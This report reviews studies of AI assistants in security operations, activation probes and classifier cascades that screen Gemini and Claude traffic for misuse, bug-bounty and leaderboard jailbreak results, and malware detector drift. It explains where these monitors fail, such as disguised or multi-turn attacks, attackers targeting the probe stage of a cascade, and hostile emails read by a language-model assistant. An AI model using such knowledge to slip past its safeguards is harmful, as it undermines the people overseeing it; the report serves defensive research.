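Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted a short summary, signs of compromise they could recognise and a next step, and they rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions during live work. Tier 3 staff need more technical detail, so the researchers recommend showing a brief explanation first and letting analysts open the rest. According to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*,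 a study based on 32 interviews found that AI tools cut the number of alerts but gave staff the new work of interpreting explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails.

Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study said they would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. If they behave that way at work, a better-written explanation could lead to worse decisions.

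Analysts may also be poor judges of what they need, because they often cannot say how they reach their own decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 employees of a working SOC on real alarms from that SOC. They correctly separated real problems from false alarms in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. The exact figure means little with so few people, all from one SOC, but they were much better at making decisions than at justifying them.

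### Experiments on accuracy and time

Rajhans (2026), who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared four explanation styles in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. The styles were a confidence display, a two- or three-sentence reason, a counterfactual, and a hybrid of a confidence bar with a reason the user could open. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style and each with an AI recommendation.

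| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their decision after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Hybrid and counterfactual explanations both beat the other two styles, and the four-point difference between them was not statistically significant. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Every participant had an explanation, so the results don't show whether any style beat a bare recommendation. Rajhans also does not report accuracy separately for alerts the AI got wrong.

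*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at for each alert. The assistant shows SHAP-based evidence for and against each type of attack but does not recommend a verdict. With a single round of suggestions, thirteen people who were not SOC analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time. Results were mixed when they went back and forth with the assistant. The experiment tested the suggestions, so it does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

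A larger trial has the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the field, describes Microsoft's test of its Security Copilot assistant on 149 novices. Microsoft reported 25.9% faster work and 7% higher accuracy. According to the review, this was a vendor's unblinded evaluation of its own product, and nobody has independently replicated it.

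### Accepting wrong advice

Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, often because it comes with a convincing reason. To measure it, an experiment has to include wrong advice and a comparison group that doesn't receive it. Bono (2025) of Microsoft did both in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. (Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files.)

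Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and had each analyst judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The first group worked without an AI agent and got the emails in random order. The second saw an agent's verdict on each email, could open a file containing its reasons, and had the emails it flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the emails in the same order as the second but did not know about the agent. Analysts earned four times as many points for catching a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one.

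The agent had judged all the sample emails correctly, so Bono introduced some errors. He changed the verdict on some malicious emails to harmless and attached a plausible reason borrowed from a similar harmless email. Each queue contained one such email and one harmless email wrongly called malicious. The table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with those who did not.

| Agent's verdict | Measure | With agent | Alone |
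|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | Analyst made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | Analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | Analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts were not statistically significant, which gives some support to Bono's claim that analysts did not simply accept them without question. The agent helped analysts to clear harmless mail correctly. But when it wrongly labelled an attack harmless, analysts were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack as colleagues working alone.

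The experiment cannot show how far the reasons caused this, because no group saw verdicts without reasons. Some analysts may never have opened the file. It was also reasonable to trust the agent, because Bono had told analysts that its "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time, which matched their queues. Analysts could use that figure to estimate how often to expect an error, but not to identify which emails had been misjudged.

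Bono proposes hiding the emails that the agent calls harmless from analysts. He calculates that they would then find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or about 3 times as many if the agent made errors at the rate in the experiment and a fifth of the mail were malicious. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from the shorter queue. The other 17% comes from knowing the agent's verdicts and reasons, and is the trial's closest estimate of the value of explanation.

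With the shorter queue, analysts miss some malicious emails they would otherwise catch. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent correctly flags 80. On Bono's figures, analysts would confirm about 70 of those. If they also read the 20 that the agent had called harmless, they would catch about 11 more, even with their overreliance on the agent. Whether catching those 11 justifies the extra reading time depends on how much damage one missed email can do.

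A less accurate model would do much more harm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that reviewed alerts together with the events behind them and details of the user and device. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it was shown part of a real attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the tools had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue altogether.

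*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared language models' explanations with descriptions of the actual attacks and gave average scores between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5. The explanations were for activity that the models had correctly identified as part of an attack, so the scores provide little reassurance about persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts, which analysts most need protection from.

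### Showing uncertainty and helping engineers

Rajhans recommends that explanations include specific warnings about when to doubt them, for example that the training data did not include this type of device. Such a warning is more useful than an overall accuracy rate because it applies to the case in front of the analyst. A confidence score alone seems to help less. It produced the lowest accuracy in Rajhans's experiment, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. Mink and colleagues' participants disagreed about such scores. One manager would have used them to set a threshold for manual checks, while a researcher said a figure of 72% would make security staff nervous. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how different confidence signals affect decisions to escalate.

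The system can also withhold its verdict, as Singh and colleagues' assistant does, or delay it until the analyst has formed a view. Singh and colleagues caution that delays can make experienced analysts more likely to ignore good advice.

Feature attributions may be more useful to the engineer who repairs the model than to a tier 1 analyst. The engineer can compare hundreds of cases and test a suspicion by retraining the model, while the analyst has to judge the reason for a single alert on the spot, with a long queue waiting. A developer in Mink and colleagues' study described a security expert and a machine-learning expert going through highlighted features together to check whether a model had learned the wrong ones. Attributions also helped Severi and colleagues' filter to find poisoned files. These uses fit the explain and change steps of the loop.

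### Explanations under an attacker's control

No study found for this report tests analysts against an attacker who manipulates the explanation. Bono's study comes closest. He invented reasons to fit the emails but did not try to make them as persuasive as possible, and analysts who saw them still missed far more attacks. A real attacker would want the same combination of a "harmless" verdict and a believable reason, and Zhang and colleagues showed that attackers can control a classifier's output and its attribution map together. If the assistant is based on a language model, the attacker may not need access to the model, because the assistant reads the attacker's email.

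Practitioners do not seem to give resistance to attack much weight when they buy tools. Only four of the 18 participants in Mink and colleagues' study named it as an important factor in their choice. A suitable experiment would add two groups to Bono's design, one that sees verdicts without reasons and one that sees reasons written by a red team trying to get attacks past the analysts.

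## Activation probes that screen traffic to Gemini and Claude

Popular language models handle too many conversations for analysts to read, so companies need software to pick out the few dangerous ones. Most of this software checks only the text. Two papers from January 2026 describe systems that also check the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempts to detect people asking its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

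Both designs are a form of observability in which a program, rather than a person, monitors the model's internal state. They produce a score but no explanation, so an engineer who wants to know why the guard flagged a prompt has to find out some other way.

### How a probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Activations carry information about the text's meaning because the model needs it to write a sensible reply. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Developers train it on harmful and harmless examples without changing the language model.

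The simplest kind, a linear probe, works as follows:

1. Take the activations for each token from a chosen layer.
2. Multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results to get a score for the token.
3. Combine the token scores into one score for the whole prompt.
4. Flag the prompt if that score is above a threshold.

If the probe combines the scores by averaging, the formula for a prompt S of n tokens is

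$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

where x_j is the list of activations for token j and w is the list of weights.

Averaging token scores works badly when a short harmful passage sits inside a long prompt. If each harmless token scores −1, each token in a harmful passage scores +4, and the threshold is 0, the average falls below the threshold whenever the harmful passage makes up less than a fifth of the prompt's tokens.

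| Prompt | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful tokens, 50 harmless | 1.5 | 4 |
| 50 harmful tokens, 9,950 harmless | about −1 | 4 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens | −1 | −1 |

With 50 harmful tokens, the average score falls below the threshold once the prompt is longer than 250 tokens. The highest score stays at 4 regardless of prompt length, so a probe that uses the maximum still detects the harmful passage.

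Taking the maximum instead causes false alarms on long prompts, because each extra harmless token is another chance for a high score by accident. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores that high, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine of them, and the probe will almost certainly flag it. One compromise is to slide a short window along the prompt, average the scores inside it at each position, and take the highest average. In the example, a ten-token window with one stray token scoring +4 and nine ordinary harmless ones averages −0.5, which is below the threshold, while a window of ten harmful tokens averages +4.

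The best way to combine scores also depends on what the probe is looking for. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Probes that averaged over all the tokens, with or without learned weights, did better than those that took a maximum. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. By contrast, a request for attack code may take up only one sentence.

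### Why probes cost almost nothing to run

A linear probe reads activations that the language model already computes to reply, so it adds only one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's Gemma models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate text classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. According to Kramár and colleagues, screening all traffic with a text classifier as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of the service.

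Probes are also quick to train, which helps defenders update them after an attack. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved it significantly. Long prompts are an exception. Kramár and colleagues report that including them in training raised the cost 22-fold, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not all fit in the memory of the specialised chips. They therefore looked for a probe that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

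### Google DeepMind's test sets

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. The training set contained 3,175 examples, none of them long prompts. About 60% were short attack requests that security experts had labelled.

The tests deliberately used material that differed from the probes' training data. The harmless material included ordinary coding requests, some short and others embedded in entire codebases, with the long prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. It also included legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach, and security conversations that never turn malicious. The attacks included short requests, requests embedded in long stretches of code, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and requests altered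 with published jailbreaks. For a final "red-teaming" set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests to disguise them.

A developer setting a probe's threshold must decide how many false alarms to accept to catch more attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of the error rates on a separate set of prompts. They weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on legitimate security questions at 2. A one-point rise in the rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as a ten-point rise in the rate of missed attacks. They weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts so heavily because real attacks are rare.

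The results depend heavily on these weights. In an earlier version of the study, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the probe that the researchers eventually selected flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts but missed 69.61% of the red-teaming set. They considered the false negative rates too high and raised the weight to 5.

### What the Gemini probes caught and missed

The selected probe uses the sliding-window method with windows of ten tokens, and it learns which tokens in a window matter most. Its score for a prompt is

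$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its learned importance. The table compares this probe with an averaged linear probe, a probe based on maximum scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers gave written instructions to classify each prompt.

| Test set | Averaged linear probe | Maximum-based probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
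|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 1.12% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 82.14% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.04% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations, wrongly flagged | 8.20% | 9.84% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.69% | 9.51% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
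| Attacks in long prompts, missed | 99.13% | 0% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 63.32% | 20.85% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Published jailbreaks, missed | 70.48% | 7.61% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Red-teaming set, missed | 47.56% | 38.52% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The two rows for long prompts show the trade-off from the worked example. The averaged probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. The maximum-based probe caught them all but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, which would make it unusable. The selected probe did well on both attacks and harmless prompts.

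The probe did much worse on attacks that were disguised or spread over several turns. It missed 42% of the red-teaming set, twice as many as Flash, and 26% of the multi-turn attacks. Flash missed far more of the published jailbreaks, though, so neither was better on every type of attack.

The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 6.18% for the averaged linear probe. Flash and Pro both had lower weighted errors than every probe. The paper states in one place that its probes perform better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but in the main results this is true only of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The margins of error for Flash and the selected probe overlap, so it is fair to say that the probe performed about as well on average and cost almost nothing.

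The selected probe still raises too many false alarms to refuse requests on its own. It would wrongly flag 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or about 7,000 in every million. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were malicious, a million prompts would contain 100 attacks.

### Sending doubtful prompts to a larger model

A cascade reduces false alarms by first using a classifier that needs little compute, then using a more compute-intensive one only in doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and uses a language model to classify the rest.

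With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap here too, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

A cascade can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe's score is uncertain. If a disguised attack gets a confidently low score, the cascade never passes it to Flash. An attacker who knows the design can therefore concentrate on fooling the probe. Kramár and colleagues avoided another weakness by using fixed thresholds to decide when to consult Flash. If the system decided at random, an attacker could resend the same prompt until the random choice was favourable.

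The attacker in what the researchers call their adaptive red-teaming set did little adapting. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, without finding out whether the rewrite had worked. The researchers had tuned its instructions beforehand, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the monitor and drew a reply at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training, so rewrites that had become harmless did not count.

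Kramár and colleagues also gave the attacker ten turns with feedback after each, but this worked no better than ten independent first attempts. This result offers little reassurance, since it may only mean that this automated attacker was bad at learning from feedback. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work by Milad Nasr and colleagues suggesting that doing so may be extremely hard or even impossible.

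Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini models in public use. The figures above come from test sets and do not show how well those probes perform on live traffic.

### Anthropic's classifier for whole exchanges

Anthropic's previous guard used two text classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read Claude's reply without seeing the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation by getting Claude to write replies that looked harmless without the prompt. Disguising replies in this way often makes the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Because these two scores differed so much, the researchers worried that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy less.

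They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the reply in the context of the prompt while Claude is writing it. This made the guard more robust in their tests but required 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they built a cascade in which a smaller text classifier read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe replaced the smaller classifier.

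This probe reads activations from every layer and has to classify replies before they are complete. Each training label, however, applies to a whole exchange, and a dangerous reply may begin with the same harmless paragraph as a safe one. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared opening an intermediate score. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm carried a heavy penalty, because in deployment a single flag stops the rest of the reply.

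They also smoothed the scores so that one odd token would not trigger a flag. In training, they averaged each score with those of the 15 tokens before it. In service, the system uses a running average,

$$m_t = a z_t + (1-a)\,m_{t-1}$$

where z_t is the score of the latest token, m_t is the running average and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older scores fade. This is convenient because the system has to remember only one number between tokens.

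If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the threshold for refusal is 0, the probe gives +3 and the text classifier gives −2. The final score is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75, so the system refuses. If the probe gave +1 instead, the score would be −0.35 and the reply would continue. In Google DeepMind's cascade, by contrast, the language model alone decides the doubtful cases.

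### Cost and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its decisions without acting on them. The system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier and flagged 0.05%. The table compares it with the earlier systems, with the previous generation's computation set to 100.

| System | Guarded model | Computing cost | Traffic refused or flagged |
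|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs roughly 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. The first cascade had already reduced computation 5.4-fold, mostly because of a newer model and more efficient software. The probe accounts for most of the remaining eightfold reduction. The small text classifier had used about 77% of the first cascade's computation, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost none leaves 23%. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10% reduces that to about 13%, or an eighth.

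The paper compares the final system's 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025. The final system compares less well with the two intermediate systems in the table, which both refused slightly less traffic than it flagged. However, these figures come from different models and periods, so small differences between them mean little.

A flag rate also differs from a false positive rate because it includes real attacks that were correctly flagged. At 0.05%, the system flags 500 exchanges in a million. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were malicious, at most 100 of those 500 flags would be correct. Whether it is acceptable to refuse the other 400 or more depends on how many of them come from scientists. The researchers noticed that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

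### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each system, offering up to $35,000 for the last two. Participants had to find a single jailbreak that worked on eight dangerous questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants could see when the guard had stopped them and try something else, so the test included adaptive attackers. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. No jailbreak got all eight questions answered at that level of detail.

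Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that this is the lowest discovery rate of the four systems. With so few discoveries, chance could easily account for the differences. The Poisson distribution describes how the number of rare, independent events varies by chance. If the expected number of discoveries is λ, the probability of making exactly k is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

For one discovery, the upper end of a 95% interval is the λ at which the chance of seeing one or none is only 2.5%. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 5.57. The lower end is the λ at which the chance of seeing one or more is 2.5%, which is 0.025. So a system that gave up one vulnerability in this test could have an expected number anywhere from almost zero to between five and six. Dividing by the number of attempts gives these intervals:

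| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The interval for the final system's rate contains the estimated rates of all the other systems. If the final system and the previous generation were equally robust, and attackers found 14 vulnerabilities across the two, the final system would account for one or none about 15% of the time because it faced fewer attempts. If the final system were only as robust as the single exchange classifier, in which attackers found two vulnerabilities, a result at least this good would occur by chance more than half the time.

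Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume independent attempts and one participant may submit thousands of variations on the same idea. The paper also notes that the quickest discovery took longer for the final system (30 hours) than for any other. That is weak evidence that the final system is harder to break, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery even if the systems are equally secure.

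The tests also differed in the guarded model, as the table of costs shows, and in the text classifiers, which moved from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for jailbreaks that worked on all eight, and paid less for partial ones. It also gave participants practice questions and marking criteria, which should have made attacks easier and so counts in the new systems' favour. But participants no longer had to use up credits to make attempts, which may have encouraged more half-hearted ones and so lowered the rate per attempt even if the guard was no better.

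The bounty programme also missed some weaknesses. In its test of the cascade of two text classifiers, no participant found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, which work on most questions in a subject, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The final system could also have universal jailbreaks that the programme missed.

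Some of the weaknesses that Anthropic found were in the software surrounding the classifiers. Bugs there sometimes worked as jailbreaks, because a classifier cannot stop an exchange if the system fails to apply it properly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend testing the service end to end.

### Does internal state add information?

A probe uses the guarded model's own interpretation of the text. This could help against a disguised request, because the model has to work out what the user wants before it can give useful help, and a smaller text classifier may fail to do so. The model computes its activations from the text, however, so a sufficiently capable classifier could in principle reach the same conclusions from the text alone.

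Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. The probe's scores correlated less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. If two classifiers make different mistakes, one can catch what the other misses. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than combining two text classifiers, which takes more compute to run.

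This is good evidence that the probe adds something to a small text classifier, but weaker evidence that access to the internal state is the reason. The probe read activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than those behind the two text classifiers. Its advantage may come from the larger model's better understanding of the text, in which case a text classifier built from Sonnet 4 would have the same advantage but need much more compute. The researchers had built such a classifier to label the probe's training data, but their comparison of errors covers only the two smaller ones. They also chose the best weights for each combination using the same exchanges on which they measured its success. This slightly inflates the results, although equal weights did almost as well.

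The other two studies had similar results and limitations. McKenzie and colleagues used Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they tried detected 55%. Combining the probe with a language model improved the results, even when that model was small and did worse than the probe alone. But the study mostly concerned ordinary conversations, and its adversarial test had only about 100 cases. In Google DeepMind's tests, the probe and Flash missed different kinds of attack. Much of that difference could be due to training, because the probe had learned from thousands of labelled examples while Flash had only written instructions.

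Probes clearly cut costs, which is reason enough to use them. They also seem to improve the text classifiers that companies can afford to run on a large scale. None of these studies has shown that probes would improve a text classifier as capable as the guarded model.

A probe reveals little to outsiders who cannot see its scores or the model's activations, and Google and Anthropic give their customers neither. Both companies have published their probe designs, but an attacker would also need the learned weights to calculate a score. Attackers can still learn from a refusal that an attempt has failed, and automated attacks can use this to guide the next attempt. Attackers with enough access to a model and its monitor can find inputs that defeat both. Probes on openly released models are more exposed because anyone can compute those models' activations.

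### Later independent tests

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran on the safeguards of several companies' models in June and July 2026. FAR.AI combined 67 mostly public jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an expert. It tried these on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five subject areas.

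| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure, from FAR.AI's press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), is a statistical lower bound, because zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3 in 1,000. All the cost estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

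The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks but counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes.

The Claude result fits Anthropic's claim to have a strong guard, but Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance. They excluded methods that adapt to the target, which they acknowledge can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They also dispute that jailbreaks make a model less useful to an attacker, citing recent research in which this effect disappeared as models became more capable. If that is right, the drop in accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured in Claude Opus 4 offers little protection for newer models.

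FAR.AI attacked complete services, each with its own safety training, filters and perhaps probes, and its results do not show which part stopped an attack. Kramár and colleagues also trained their probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, while many of FAR.AI's requests concerned weapons. The table is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's probe works and Google's does not. Timm and colleagues recommend using activation monitors as one of several layers, alongside text filters and monitoring of reasoning traces.

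Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models, and the multi-turn attacks exposed weaknesses in every model. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the test used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with single prompts to 11.16% over several turns. For Gemini 3 Pro it rose from about 18% to 73%. The rate fell for Amazon's Nova models, so longer attacks do not always work better. The increase for Gemini is consistent with the multi-turn attacks that Google DeepMind's probe missed. The Claude result is weaker evidence about Anthropic's probe, which covers only certain weapons and would ignore attacks on other subjects.

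iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a similar finding from the AI safety company Gray Swan, whose tests showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

To measure how much a probe contributes, a tester would have to run the same attacks on the same service with and without the probe, letting the attackers adapt each time. Outsiders could do this only if Google or Anthropic gave them access to both versions.

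## Malware and spam filters that are retrained

Malware and spam filters show what years of retraining do to a detector, which the probes on Gemini and Claude are too new to show. Retraining keeps the filters useful as attackers change their methods, but it also gives attackers some influence over them, because part of the new training data comes from the attackers.

### Why detectors age

Malware authors rewrite their code to escape detection and invent new kinds of malware. Harmless apps change too, as developers update them and use new features of the phone's software. Because of this concept drift, a detector trained on last year's apps gradually meets apps unlike those it learned from. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on a year's worth of apps and found that its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. The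 F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of malware caught. A perfect detector scores 1.

Many researchers overlooked this decline because they shuffled apps from several years before dividing them into training and test sets. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of this shuffling on two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016.

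| Test | DREBIN (F1) | MaMaDroid (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Same years, 90% malware in training and test | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Shuffling lets a detector train on programs newer than some of those it is tested on. Malware comes in families, groups of programs that behave alike, and a shuffled training set probably contains members of every family in the test. Once deployed, a detector meets families that did not exist when it was trained. In the realistic test (the middle row), DREBIN caught an average of 48% of each month's malware and MaMaDroid caught 20%.

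The last row shows how an unrealistic mix of apps can hide the problem. If 90% of the test apps are malware, a program that flags every app scores 0.95. Pendlebury and colleagues estimate that about 10% of Android apps are malware, so they treat the middle row as the real performance.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, used newer data covering a much longer period, with just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and did not update them. The table shows results for the most accurate, which uses decision trees.

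| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 (not used in training) | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false positive rate fell as the detector aged, so a team that tracked only false alarms would have thought the detector was improving. To notice that it was getting worse, the team would have had to label a sample of the apps the detector had classified as harmless.

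One possible remedy is to give the detector more kinds of information. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) recorded three things about 858,859 apps from the same years: the contents of their files, their behaviour when run in a test environment, and the way their functions call each other. All three became less useful for detecting malware in later apps. When the decision-tree detector used only file contents, its F1 score fell from 0.92 on apps from the training period to 0.40 on somewhat later apps and 0.36 on the latest. Combining the three kinds of information made no difference on the somewhat later apps (0.40) but raised the score on the latest ones to 0.48. That gain is uncertain, because scores varied widely and the paper reports the best combination tried for each test.

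These benchmarks show why retraining is necessary, but they don't measure how well commercial products work, because no security company would go a decade without updating a detector.

### Choosing which apps to label

Retraining needs correctly labelled apps, and labelling takes a lot of work because someone has to examine each app. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand. They tested active learning, in which a person labels only the apps the detector is least sure about. For DREBIN, labelling 1% of new apps (709 over two years) raised the average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82, so the first 1% of the labels provided more than half of the gain. Quarantining doubtful apps instead gave an F1 of 0.72, but someone would then have had to check 10,283 apps.

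*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. Active learning does not guarantee steady results, partly because a detector can misclassify a sample with high confidence, especially one from a new family, and the sample is then never selected for labelling.

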